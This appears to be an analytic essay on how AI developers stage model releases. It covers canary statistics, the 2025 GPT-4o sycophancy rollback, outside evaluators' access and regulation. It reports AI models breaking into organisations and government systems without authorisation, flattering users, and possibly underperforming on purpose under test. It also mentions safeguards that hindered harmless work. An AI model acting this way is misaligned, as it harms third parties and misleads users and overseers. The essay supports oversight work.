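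Developers need records to notice a failure in time. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. If an attacker extracted a working exploit and waited two months to use it, those records would be gone. Developers have been slow to find or disclose failures even in their own tests, where they control the logs. Anthropic learned that Claude had broken into three organisations when it went back over 141,000 evaluation runs. Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September, only after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, though Google may have known earlier.

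Commercial pressure works against the third premise. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for more safety testing, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Chris Boehm, a security executive at Zero Networks, called the release of Fable 5 partly competitive, "plain and simple", in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

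Developers do sometimes resist the pressure. Anthropic announced its pause in general releases eleven days after its stock market debut, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Investors don't always punish restraint. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although a single day's price has many causes. How developers plan expansion is more worrying. Before the first group could have reported anything, OpenAI promised that paying users would get Astra within days. It could still have stopped, but only by breaking a public schedule. If developers instead stated a condition for expanding access, they would need favourable evidence before continuing.

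Withdrawal works well for models on the developer's servers. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned by 1 July. But the shutdown also took the models away from the defenders in Project Glasswing, and cutting off access does not take back an exploit that someone has already obtained.

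A developer also cannot recall a copy. Rivals can train their own models on Claude's answers (distillation), and Anthropic says it has already detected large-scale attempts. Anyone who steals the weights gets the model without its classifiers, and access stages no longer limit its use. Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models on highly restricted computing clusters to make theft harder. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Earlier stages therefore relied on systems with many undiscovered faults, though without knowing their severity it is unclear how close anyone could have come to the weights.

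### Learning, or a head start

Developers say they limit the first stage of a release to learn how a model will behave in public and to give defenders a head start. The first purpose requires users who resemble the public, including careless and hostile ones, while the second requires people who can repair software that millions of others use. Glasswing was designed for the second purpose, so Anthropic learned more from it about patching than about misuse.

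Learning from a staged release and giving defenders a head start also take different amounts of time. Learning can stop when another week of use would no longer change the decision. A head start has to last until defenders have installed the fixes, and it loses its value once attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released Astra, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity, five months after Mythos Preview.

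Firefox offers some evidence that a head start helps defenders. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says that each round of work on the browser with Claude in 2026 left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. The two models ran in separate scanning campaigns, so part of the difference may come from how Mozilla ran them. If most of the difference comes from the model, defenders need a new head start with every major release.

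### Who has to wait

Restricted access also withholds benefits from those excluded, some of whom are defenders. Boehm argues that a capability available to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle" for the industry. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers to need the most advanced cyber tools, so 200 partners are at most 0.1 per cent of them. The partners maintain widely shared software, so their repairs protect far more people than the partners themselves, but they don't fix code that an excluded organisation, such as a small hospital, wrote for itself.

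Widening access while blocking some uses also has drawbacks. Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public* reports that some security professionals complained that Fable 5's safeguards hindered innocuous work. Even in version 5.2, an older model handles most biology research. Willison, who was not among the selected partners in April, thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off, but a researcher who loses months of work on a treatment might disagree.

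Anthropic chose the second group of Glasswing partners by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most of them, such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is defensible, but it favours organisations that are already large, and some of the early partners compete with companies that had to wait. Nationality is a second source of conflict. Ten days after Anthropic admitted partners from more than 15 countries, the US order barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing the new models.

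In June Penn had no clear timeline for a standard application process. By November organisations could apply for Mythos through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, although Anthropic still decided which applicants got access. Business customers could also use Mythos without verification inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws.

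## Canary releases, stopping rules and rollback

A canary release goes first to users picked at random, so that they can represent everyone else, whereas a staged release to partners goes to users the developer has chosen. Software engineers named it after the caged canaries that miners used to take underground because gas overcame the birds before it overcame people.

### Splitting the traffic

Google's guidance for its reliability engineers defines canarying as a "partial and time-limited deployment of a change", together with its evaluation. Suppose the online shop wants to replace the model behind its chatbot. It would take four steps:

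1. It assigns 1 per cent of customers at random to the new model. These customers are the canary group. Another random 1 per cent, who stay on the old model, are the control group.
2. It runs both models at the same time.
3. It compares the groups on a few measures that it chose beforehand.
4. If the new model is clearly worse, the shop returns the canary group to the old one. If the new model is about as good, the shop raises its share to 10 per cent and compares again. If the data don't settle the matter, it holds the share at 1 per cent and keeps counting.

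Google warns against the simpler method of switching everyone to the new version and comparing this week with last week, because people use a service differently on different days. The warning matters even more for language models, since Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour in a typical category varied more between weeks than between models.

A developer running a canary release has to count failures separately for each version. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20 per cent of its requests but gets only 5 per cent of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1 per cent. Fewer users are affected, but an engineer who watches only the overall rate could mistake the fault for ordinary noise.

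Google recommends ranking possible measures by how well they reflect problems users would notice, and using no more than about a dozen. For an ordinary web service, the best ones are failed requests and slow responses. These are much less useful for a shop's chatbot, because the server records a successful request even when the model flatters a customer or invents a returns policy. The shop also needs people or another model to grade a sample of the replies.

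A canary release should assign each customer, rather than each message, to one version of the model. Google describes how the canary's response to one request can change the user's next request, which may then go to the control. In a chat, every reply affects the next request because it becomes part of the prompt. If one customer's messages went to both models, each model would be continuing a conversation partly written by the other.

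*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system Google uses to compare canaries with controls automatically. It evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day and returns a pass or fail for each. A change fails if any single check fails. The system tests only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either is healthy. A chatbot that gives wrong answers 5 per cent of the time will pass if its predecessor did the same, so the shop also needs an absolute limit on wrong answers.

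### A/B tests and shadow tests

Companies use the same random split for A/B tests, which compare two versions to learn which one users prefer. Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process", and the statistics are the same. But canaries are used to detect harm, and a version that users prefer in an A/B test can still fail a canary.

In a shadow test, which Google calls traffic teeing, the old model answers every user while the new model gets copies of their requests. Engineers study the new model's answers, but users never see them, so a bad answer puts no user at risk. The test can cover all traffic if the developer has enough computing capacity.

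The drawback of a shadow test is that customers don't react to the new model. If it misunderstands a customer, the customer's next message will still be a reply to the old model. A shadow agent is even harder to run, because the shop has to block or simulate actions such as refunds to avoid issuing them twice. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is close to a shadow test, but it replays past conversations instead of copying live ones.

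A developer can first run a shadow test, to catch faults visible in a single reply before any user sees them, and then a canary release, to find faults that appear only when people respond to the model.

### How much traffic a canary needs

Suppose the old model fails in 10 of every 100,000 turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply. The developer wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing if the new model fails twice as often, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. With failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs

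$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}\approx 186{,}000 \text{ turns}.$$

The 1.645 comes from the false-alarm rate in a one-sided test for a rise, and the 0.842 comes from the 80 per cent power. The developer compares about 19 failures in the control group with about 37 in the canary group.

The faulty model causes about 19 extra failures during the canary, whereas it would cause about 10,000 over 100 million turns of a full release. A service with 100 million turns a day could collect the 186,000 turns from a 1 per cent canary in under five hours. It should still run the canary for longer, because a five-hour run in the morning would miss people who use the service at night.

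The calculation assumes that turns are independent and that the developer counts every failure correctly. Neither is realistic, and the numbers grow quickly:

| Situation | Turns needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Independent turns, every failure counted | 186,000 |
| 20 turns per user, with a correlation of 0.05 between them | 363,000 |
| A grader misses a fifth of failures and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless turns | 2.2 million |
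| The developer relies on user reports, and users report 1 failure in 50 | 9.3 million |

The grader in the third row raises about 100 false flags for every 8 real failures it finds in the old model. This happens even though the grader sounds accurate, because harmless turns are so common. The developer can fix much of this problem by having people check the flags without knowing which model wrote the reply. With those checks, the developer needs about 232,000 turns per group and has to check about 520 flags in all.

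More traffic doesn't help if the grader's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose the new model writes in a slightly different style, and the grader wrongly flags 1.1 in 1,000 of its harmless turns instead of 1. This adds 10 flags per 100,000 turns, as many as a real doubling of the failure rate. A grader biased toward flattery would instead miss some of a sycophantic model's failures.

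The last row is about failures that users don't notice or don't bother to report. A customer who can't complete a purchase will complain, but one who gets a confident, false answer about a warranty may believe it. The developer will get fewer complaints as the model becomes more convincing.

A canary release is as unlikely to detect very rare failures as a simulation of the same size. A 1 per cent canary over 100 million turns covers a million turns, so it has only about a 9.5 per cent chance of detecting a failure that occurs once in 10 million turns. If the new model handled the other 99 million turns, it would produce about ten such failures. The canary would need about 30 million turns to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one. Any failure it does detect has already happened to a real user.

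### Looking at the data early

Engineers want to stop a bad canary as soon as possible, so they check the results as they come in. With an ordinary test, these repeated checks raise the rate of false alarms. Suppose the two versions are equally good and an engineer tests for a difference in either direction at the 5 per cent level, five times at equal intervals. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent, or slightly lower if the engineer tests only for a rise. It would be 23 per cent if each test used only new data, but each test includes the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to be similar.

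One remedy is to use a stricter threshold at each look. If the engineer raises an alarm only when a difference that large would occur by chance at most 1.6 per cent of the time, the five looks together have a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent. But she must fix the number of looks in advance.

An anytime-valid test lets an engineer check the results after every failure, for as long as she likes. It works like a series of bets. Suppose the canary and control groups are the same size. If the two versions are equally good, each new failure is as likely to come from the canary as from the control. The engineer starts with a score of 1 and bets that the new version fails twice as often. She multiplies her score by 4/3 for each failure from the canary and by 2/3 for each one from the control.

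If there is no difference, the average multiplier is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac43+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23=1,$$

so on average she gains nothing. A score that starts at 1 and gains nothing on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If she stops the canary when it does, her false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent, no matter how often she looks.

The method is fastest when the new version is much worse, which is also when speed matters most. If the new version fails twice as often, the score takes about 185,000 turns per group on average to reach 20, which is similar to what the fixed test needs. If it fails ten times as often, the score takes about 13,000 turns.

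*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a more general test based on counts of events such as errors or successful sign-ins, and gives canary testing as one use. Netflix has used sequential tests to reduce the risk of new software, according to *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022). In the streaming canary that paper analyses, the researchers could reach a result sooner by adjusting for differences between devices.

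A canary release may raise no alarm simply because it is too small to detect a regression. The developer should therefore increase traffic to the new version only after that version passes a non-inferiority test. An anytime-valid method can supply the confidence bound for this test, and the bound stays valid however often the developer checks it.

Restarting a failed canary without changing the model gives it another chance to pass by luck. Davidovič and Beyer saw an additional risk at Google, where their system learns normal behaviour from past releases. If engineers keep retrying a change with a real fault, the system eventually classifies the fault as normal.

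### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

None of these statistics would have stopped OpenAI's best-known failed update, because nobody was counting the relevant failure.

OpenAI made many candidate versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the article. The review included offline evaluations of skills such as maths and coding, and of personality and general usefulness. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. Experienced staff talked to each model in informal "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the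 candidates in an A/B test, which recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used ChatGPT.

The offline evaluations generally looked good. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees told the *Times* that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

The vibe check went less well. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH had felt off to the team because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account. It says some testers felt the model was slightly off, but were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Both accounts may be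 true if the Slack discussion was not part of the formal review, but they differ on how clear the warning was.

OpenAI launched an update that scored well and that users liked, even though some testers had a bad feeling about it. The company later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday was convinced that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

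OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although Anthropic had built one in 2022. The A/B test had no suitable measure either, because it counted approval, which flattery increases. A larger canary with the same measures would only have increased confidence in the decision to pass HH.

OpenAI overruled its testers' judgement, which Willison considers the biggest mistake. But a developer that blocks every update that feels slightly off to someone will hold back many good ones, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers' doubts turned out to be justified. It could have investigated the doubt by measuring how often each version flattered users. If the old version did so in 10 per cent of suitable conversations and HH in 20 per cent, about 155 conversations with each would have given an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If a developer thinks to test for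 a fault this common, a small test is enough.

The speed of the rollout made things worse. OpenAI went from a small test to all users in about a day, then spent two days monitoring the results. If OpenAI had stopped at 5 per cent over the weekend, about 25 million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have been exposed. The complaints might have taken longer to stand out, but a group of that size would probably have produced many of them, since they came quickly and concerned ordinary conversations.

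OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
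- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI has since blocked at least one launch over a model's behaviour. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of two faults, both of which were worse than in its predecessor, according to Boursorama's *OpenAI renonce à lancer une nouvelle IA, jugée insuffisamment contrôlée* (2026). Those faults are closer to the company's traditional safety concerns than flattery is, so the case doesn't show how OpenAI would treat another model that users like because it flatters them.

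### Harm that comes later

In its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A canary release that lasts only a few days can't measure effects that take months to appear.

Emotional dependence is one example. Before the HH update, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may be a result of loneliness rather than its cause. Still, the finding makes whether users return daily a poor measure of success, because an increase could mean that a model is more useful or that lonely people are becoming attached to it.

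The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases. The list also doesn't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, and did not see the scale of the problem.

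Later in 2025 the developer estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a canary would need only about 26,500 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the rate, if the grader made no mistakes. The developer would have to keep each group on its version long enough for the effect to develop, perhaps for weeks. In the meantime it could release the new model to everyone else and keep a small control group on the old one, but it should not leave people on a version it already believes is worse for them.

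Coding agents cause another kind of delayed harm. A security hole in a program they write may go unnoticed until someone exploits it a year later. No canary will run that long, so the developer has to look for security holes directly, for example by having experts review a random sample of code from both versions of the model.

### What developers disclose

AI developers have published little about how they run canary releases. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is among the most detailed, but it leaves out how many people took part in the A/B test, how long it lasted and what result would have stopped the launch. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its engineers "deploy to small 'canary' groups first", in a report on serving faults that had reached users anyway, but gave no group sizes, durations or stopping rules.

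Anthropic said it was slow to find those faults because its evaluations were noisy, user complaints looked much like the usual ones, and privacy controls often kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. A canary that relies on grading replies also conflicts with privacy, since someone or something has to read them.

Overlapping changes contaminate each other's results, so Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time. The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 followed three changes by Anthropic that affected different parts of the traffic on different schedules. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users described very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic later promised that any change that might make Claude less capable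 would get a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which the change runs for a while before it spreads.

OpenAI has published more about the steps before and after a canary release than about the canary itself. Its system cards include forecasts, and the company says it keeps monitoring some categories of disallowed content after launch and adjusts its safeguards.

Outsiders can't tell how much protection a canary gives without figures on how many updates it has stopped. Such figures are rare even for ordinary software. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. An AI developer could publish a similar estimate without revealing anything about its users.

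### What a rollback restores

The last of the seven software promises is that engineers can undo a bad release. For a model on the developer's servers, this is true in the narrow sense that the developer can switch users back to the old weights, prompts and settings if it has kept them.

Noticing the fault is often the slowest step in a rollback. Anthropic took eight days to roll back the faulty server configuration of August 2025, and 15 days to fix the Claude Code bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning. A lower default for how much Claude reasons lasted from 4 March to 7 April 2026. Anthropic had made that change deliberately and announced it. Its tests had suggested only a slight loss of quality, but users disliked the result.

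A rollback may restore a version that also has faults. OpenAI replaced HH with GG, an update from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed only the worst of the flattery.

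Other consequences remain even if the old version is perfect:

- **Actions.** An agent that has deleted a file, sent an email or broken into a computer has already done so. One of OpenAI's models intruded on several Australian government sites and databases in June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August and told the government on 10 September. After disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, it paused training of its most advanced models, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The pause could prevent new intrusions but not undo the old ones.
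- **Information.** Once a model has revealed a password or explained how to make a weapon, the recipient keeps the information. Google excludes incidents such as data leaks from its calculation of what a canary puts at risk.
- **Weights.** As with GPT-2, the developer cannot recall weights that it has published.
- **Reliance.** Users may have acted on bad advice or become attached to the model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less inclined to validate users, some said they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

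Some of the old model's inputs also change after a rollback. Conversations that began with HH still contained its replies, so when users returned to them, the restored model would have read HH's flattery as part of the prompt.

A developer can make more of an agent's actions reversible. The online shop could have its agent move files to a recycling bin instead of deleting them, hold refunds for a day, and log every action with the version that took it. After a rollback, staff could use the log to find and reverse what the bad version did. The developer can't add these safeguards to systems that belong to someone else.

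### When a canary protects users

A canary adds real protection when six conditions hold:

1. The failure is common enough to appear in the canary's traffic.
2. It shows up while the canary is running.
3. Someone measures it, with a grader that treats both versions alike.
4. The two groups are random and run at the same time.
5. The developer has fixed in advance what will stop the release, and follows that rule even if users like the new version.
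6. A few failures do limited harm, and the developer can repair it or compensate the people affected.

A chatbot that starts giving wrong delivery fees meets all six conditions if the shop checks its answers. HH failed the third and probably the fifth. An agent that sometimes breaks into other companies' computers fails the sixth, so the developer needs to stop it before the canary release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

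Deliberate misuse also fails the sixth condition if one success can cause severe harm, and assigning users to the canary at random does little to keep attackers out. With a 1 per cent canary, someone who opens 100 accounts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one into it. The developer can restrict the canary to vetted or long-standing accounts, but then the group is no longer a random sample of users.

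## Who can check or overrule the developer

The developer designs most of the evaluations, judges the results, picks the first users and sets the pace of the rollout. Outsiders can test the model, audit how the developer reached its decision, advise on the release, or block it, but someone who can do one of these often can't do the others. For example, SecureBio may find that a model helps with dangerous biology but have no say in its release, and an official who can block the release may never have tested the model.

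### How long testers get

Outside testers usually work to the developer's launch schedule. The system cards and test reports that miclchen quotes give these periods, including some for CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation:

| Model | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks of testing; access began four weeks before release |
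| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week, including at least two to three days of attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week |

The list covers only tests whose length was published, so they may not be typical. Some of the published figures are also hard to compare. For example, OpenAI says METR's work on the o3 and o4-mini models took 15 days, while METR says it took three weeks. The two figures agree only if OpenAI counted working days.

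The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. METR had three weeks, or 15 business days, with GPT-5, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, only six of them weekdays. Outside testers had longer in 2024, with access to successive snapshots of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch.

By the rule of three, a shorter test gives a weaker bound on the failure rate. If testers can run 50 independent tasks a week, one week without a failure gives an upper bound of about 6 per cent, and four such weeks bring it down to 1.5 per cent. More time also allows better tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build their own scaffolds or rerun tests that went wrong,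 so they mostly find obvious faults. But a longer test may delay the launch, or start so early that the testers get a checkpoint quite different from the final model.

### What testers can see

How much a tester can conclude also depends on what the developer reveals. With black-box access, testers can only send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside, such as the probability of each token. White-box access opens up everything, including the model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues combine these with information and time into three access levels:

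| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusals | System prompt, topics left out of training, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning | Also sampling settings and the developer's evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
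| AL3 | White-box, including direct access to the classifiers | Also full internal reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the outside result |

Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A tester who can see the token probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of that exact answer in a single pass, although this leaves out every other wording of the answer. White-box testers could also look for internal signs that a model is underperforming on purpose, which may not show in its answers alone.

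Limited access weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones, because a black-box tester who fails to get a working attack from a model may just have lacked time or tools.

Outside evaluators also need information to check a developer's claims. OpenAI assured METR that the evaluator's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful, but METR could not verify it from the assurance alone. With full reports and transcripts, METR could have looked for badly run tests and results the company had left out.

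Developers have reasons to limit outside access, because token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and evaluators who work with several companies may carry secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with controlled interfaces, on-site work and confidentiality agreements. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach". They found no case of outsiders doing white-box testing on a closed model, so the benefits of AL3 are largely extrapolated from open models.

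### Evaluators inside the company

Even a white-box tester may not learn that the developer tried ten checkpoints before one passed. To find out, an auditor needs the company's records and preferably a chance to talk to its staff.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and about as much access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

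Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. If a reviewer on those terms publishes no criticism, readers can't tell whether it had none or Anthropic withheld permission. Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although one source said Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

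Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Its arrangement with the consulting company Accenture does not fit this standard well. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but METR relies on companies for access and computing power. The developer also chooses its evaluators, so an evaluator that criticizes one company has to worry about whether the next will give it access.

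Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that bank examiners work for an authority that can order the bank to change its behaviour, while METR can only publish its findings.

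METR's separate study of the pace of development at Anthropic shows what deep access can achieve. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that Anthropic's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which passages were removed for which purpose. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

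METR also advises by publishing its opinion on whether the developer's conclusions hold. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it expected the company to revise the public version as METR's updated review had anticipated. METR and Anthropic disagreed on the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

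After the longer study, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying in a comment Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic seems already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. An outside judgment about whether a threshold has been crossed changes what Anthropic may do with a model only if Anthropic accepts it.

### What the law can stop

The European Commission can overrule a developer. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so these powers mostly apply after release.

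The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. A developer can refuse to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, and show compliance by other means. Of the rules discussed here, the Code comes closest to a statistical release gate:

- **Evidence.** Evaluations must be rigorous and reproducible, but the Code fixes no number of runs and no confidence level. A developer and the Commission could still disagree about whether 200 clean runs are enough.
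- **Safety margins.** When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that attackers get around.
- **Staged access.** The Code lists this as one safeguard that a developer may use. It isn't a general duty.
- **Outside testers.** They must get "appropriate" access, which the Code doesn't spell out. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum, but that is their interpretation.

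In the United States, state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It also requires them to report serious safety incidents and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes both laws and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation and says it is time to go further.

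A developer can satisfy a disclosure rule by honestly reporting a small, badly designed test. It can also write one document for the law and use another to make its decisions. The blogger thezvi says Anthropic has done something like this, with a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. The companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but a company that breaks the pledge faces no legal penalty under the accord.

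### Two interventions in June 2026

The US government delayed one frontier model and shut down two others in June 2026 without a licensing law for AI.

The US government cited security concerns when it asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6. Financial Express, drawing on reports by Reuters and The Information, says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI would begin with a limited preview for selected partners, and the government would approve access customer by customer. Few details were available about who would qualify or how the government would handle access later. OpenAI released the model in July.

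An export control directive ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and left it only hours to comply. This led the company to switch both models off for everyone. The National Security Agency reportedly lost its access to Mythos as well. Public access to Fable 5 returned by 1 July.

The reasons for the order are disputed. Senator Mark Warner said the agency's chief had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours during a test. But Financial Express also describes a long quarrel in which Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. The order could have come from concern about Mythos's capabilities, from the quarrel, or from both.

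The two cases show that a government can act quickly. But Financial Express reports no failure rate, capability score or safeguard test that either company had to meet before the restrictions would end, so the cases don't show that a government can act on evidence.

### The dispute over a mandatory gate

Developers have a good case for making release decisions themselves. They can see the failed runs, the training data, the early checkpoints and their employees' daily use of the model, and they can change a safeguard the same day they find a flaw in it. Outsiders struggle even with excellent access. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain. A regulator with less access could easily block a harmless model or pass a dangerous one. Developers can also decide against releasing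 their own models, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, calls the idea of testing and approving models before release "a DMV for AI", after the US offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicts that models would wait in line, that China would win, and that the regulated companies would end up controlling the regulator. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, quotes his remarks in *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

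Developers who know a system well aren't necessarily impartial about it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a race for market share and investors' money is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and points out that Amodei's company is winning that race. Amodei agrees at least in part, writing that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

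Amodei wants the US government to treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to pass outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A government agency or licensed private organisations would do the testing. The government could block a model only over one of these risks, and there would be protections against political favouritism. The Fable 5 order is a good reason to include those protections.

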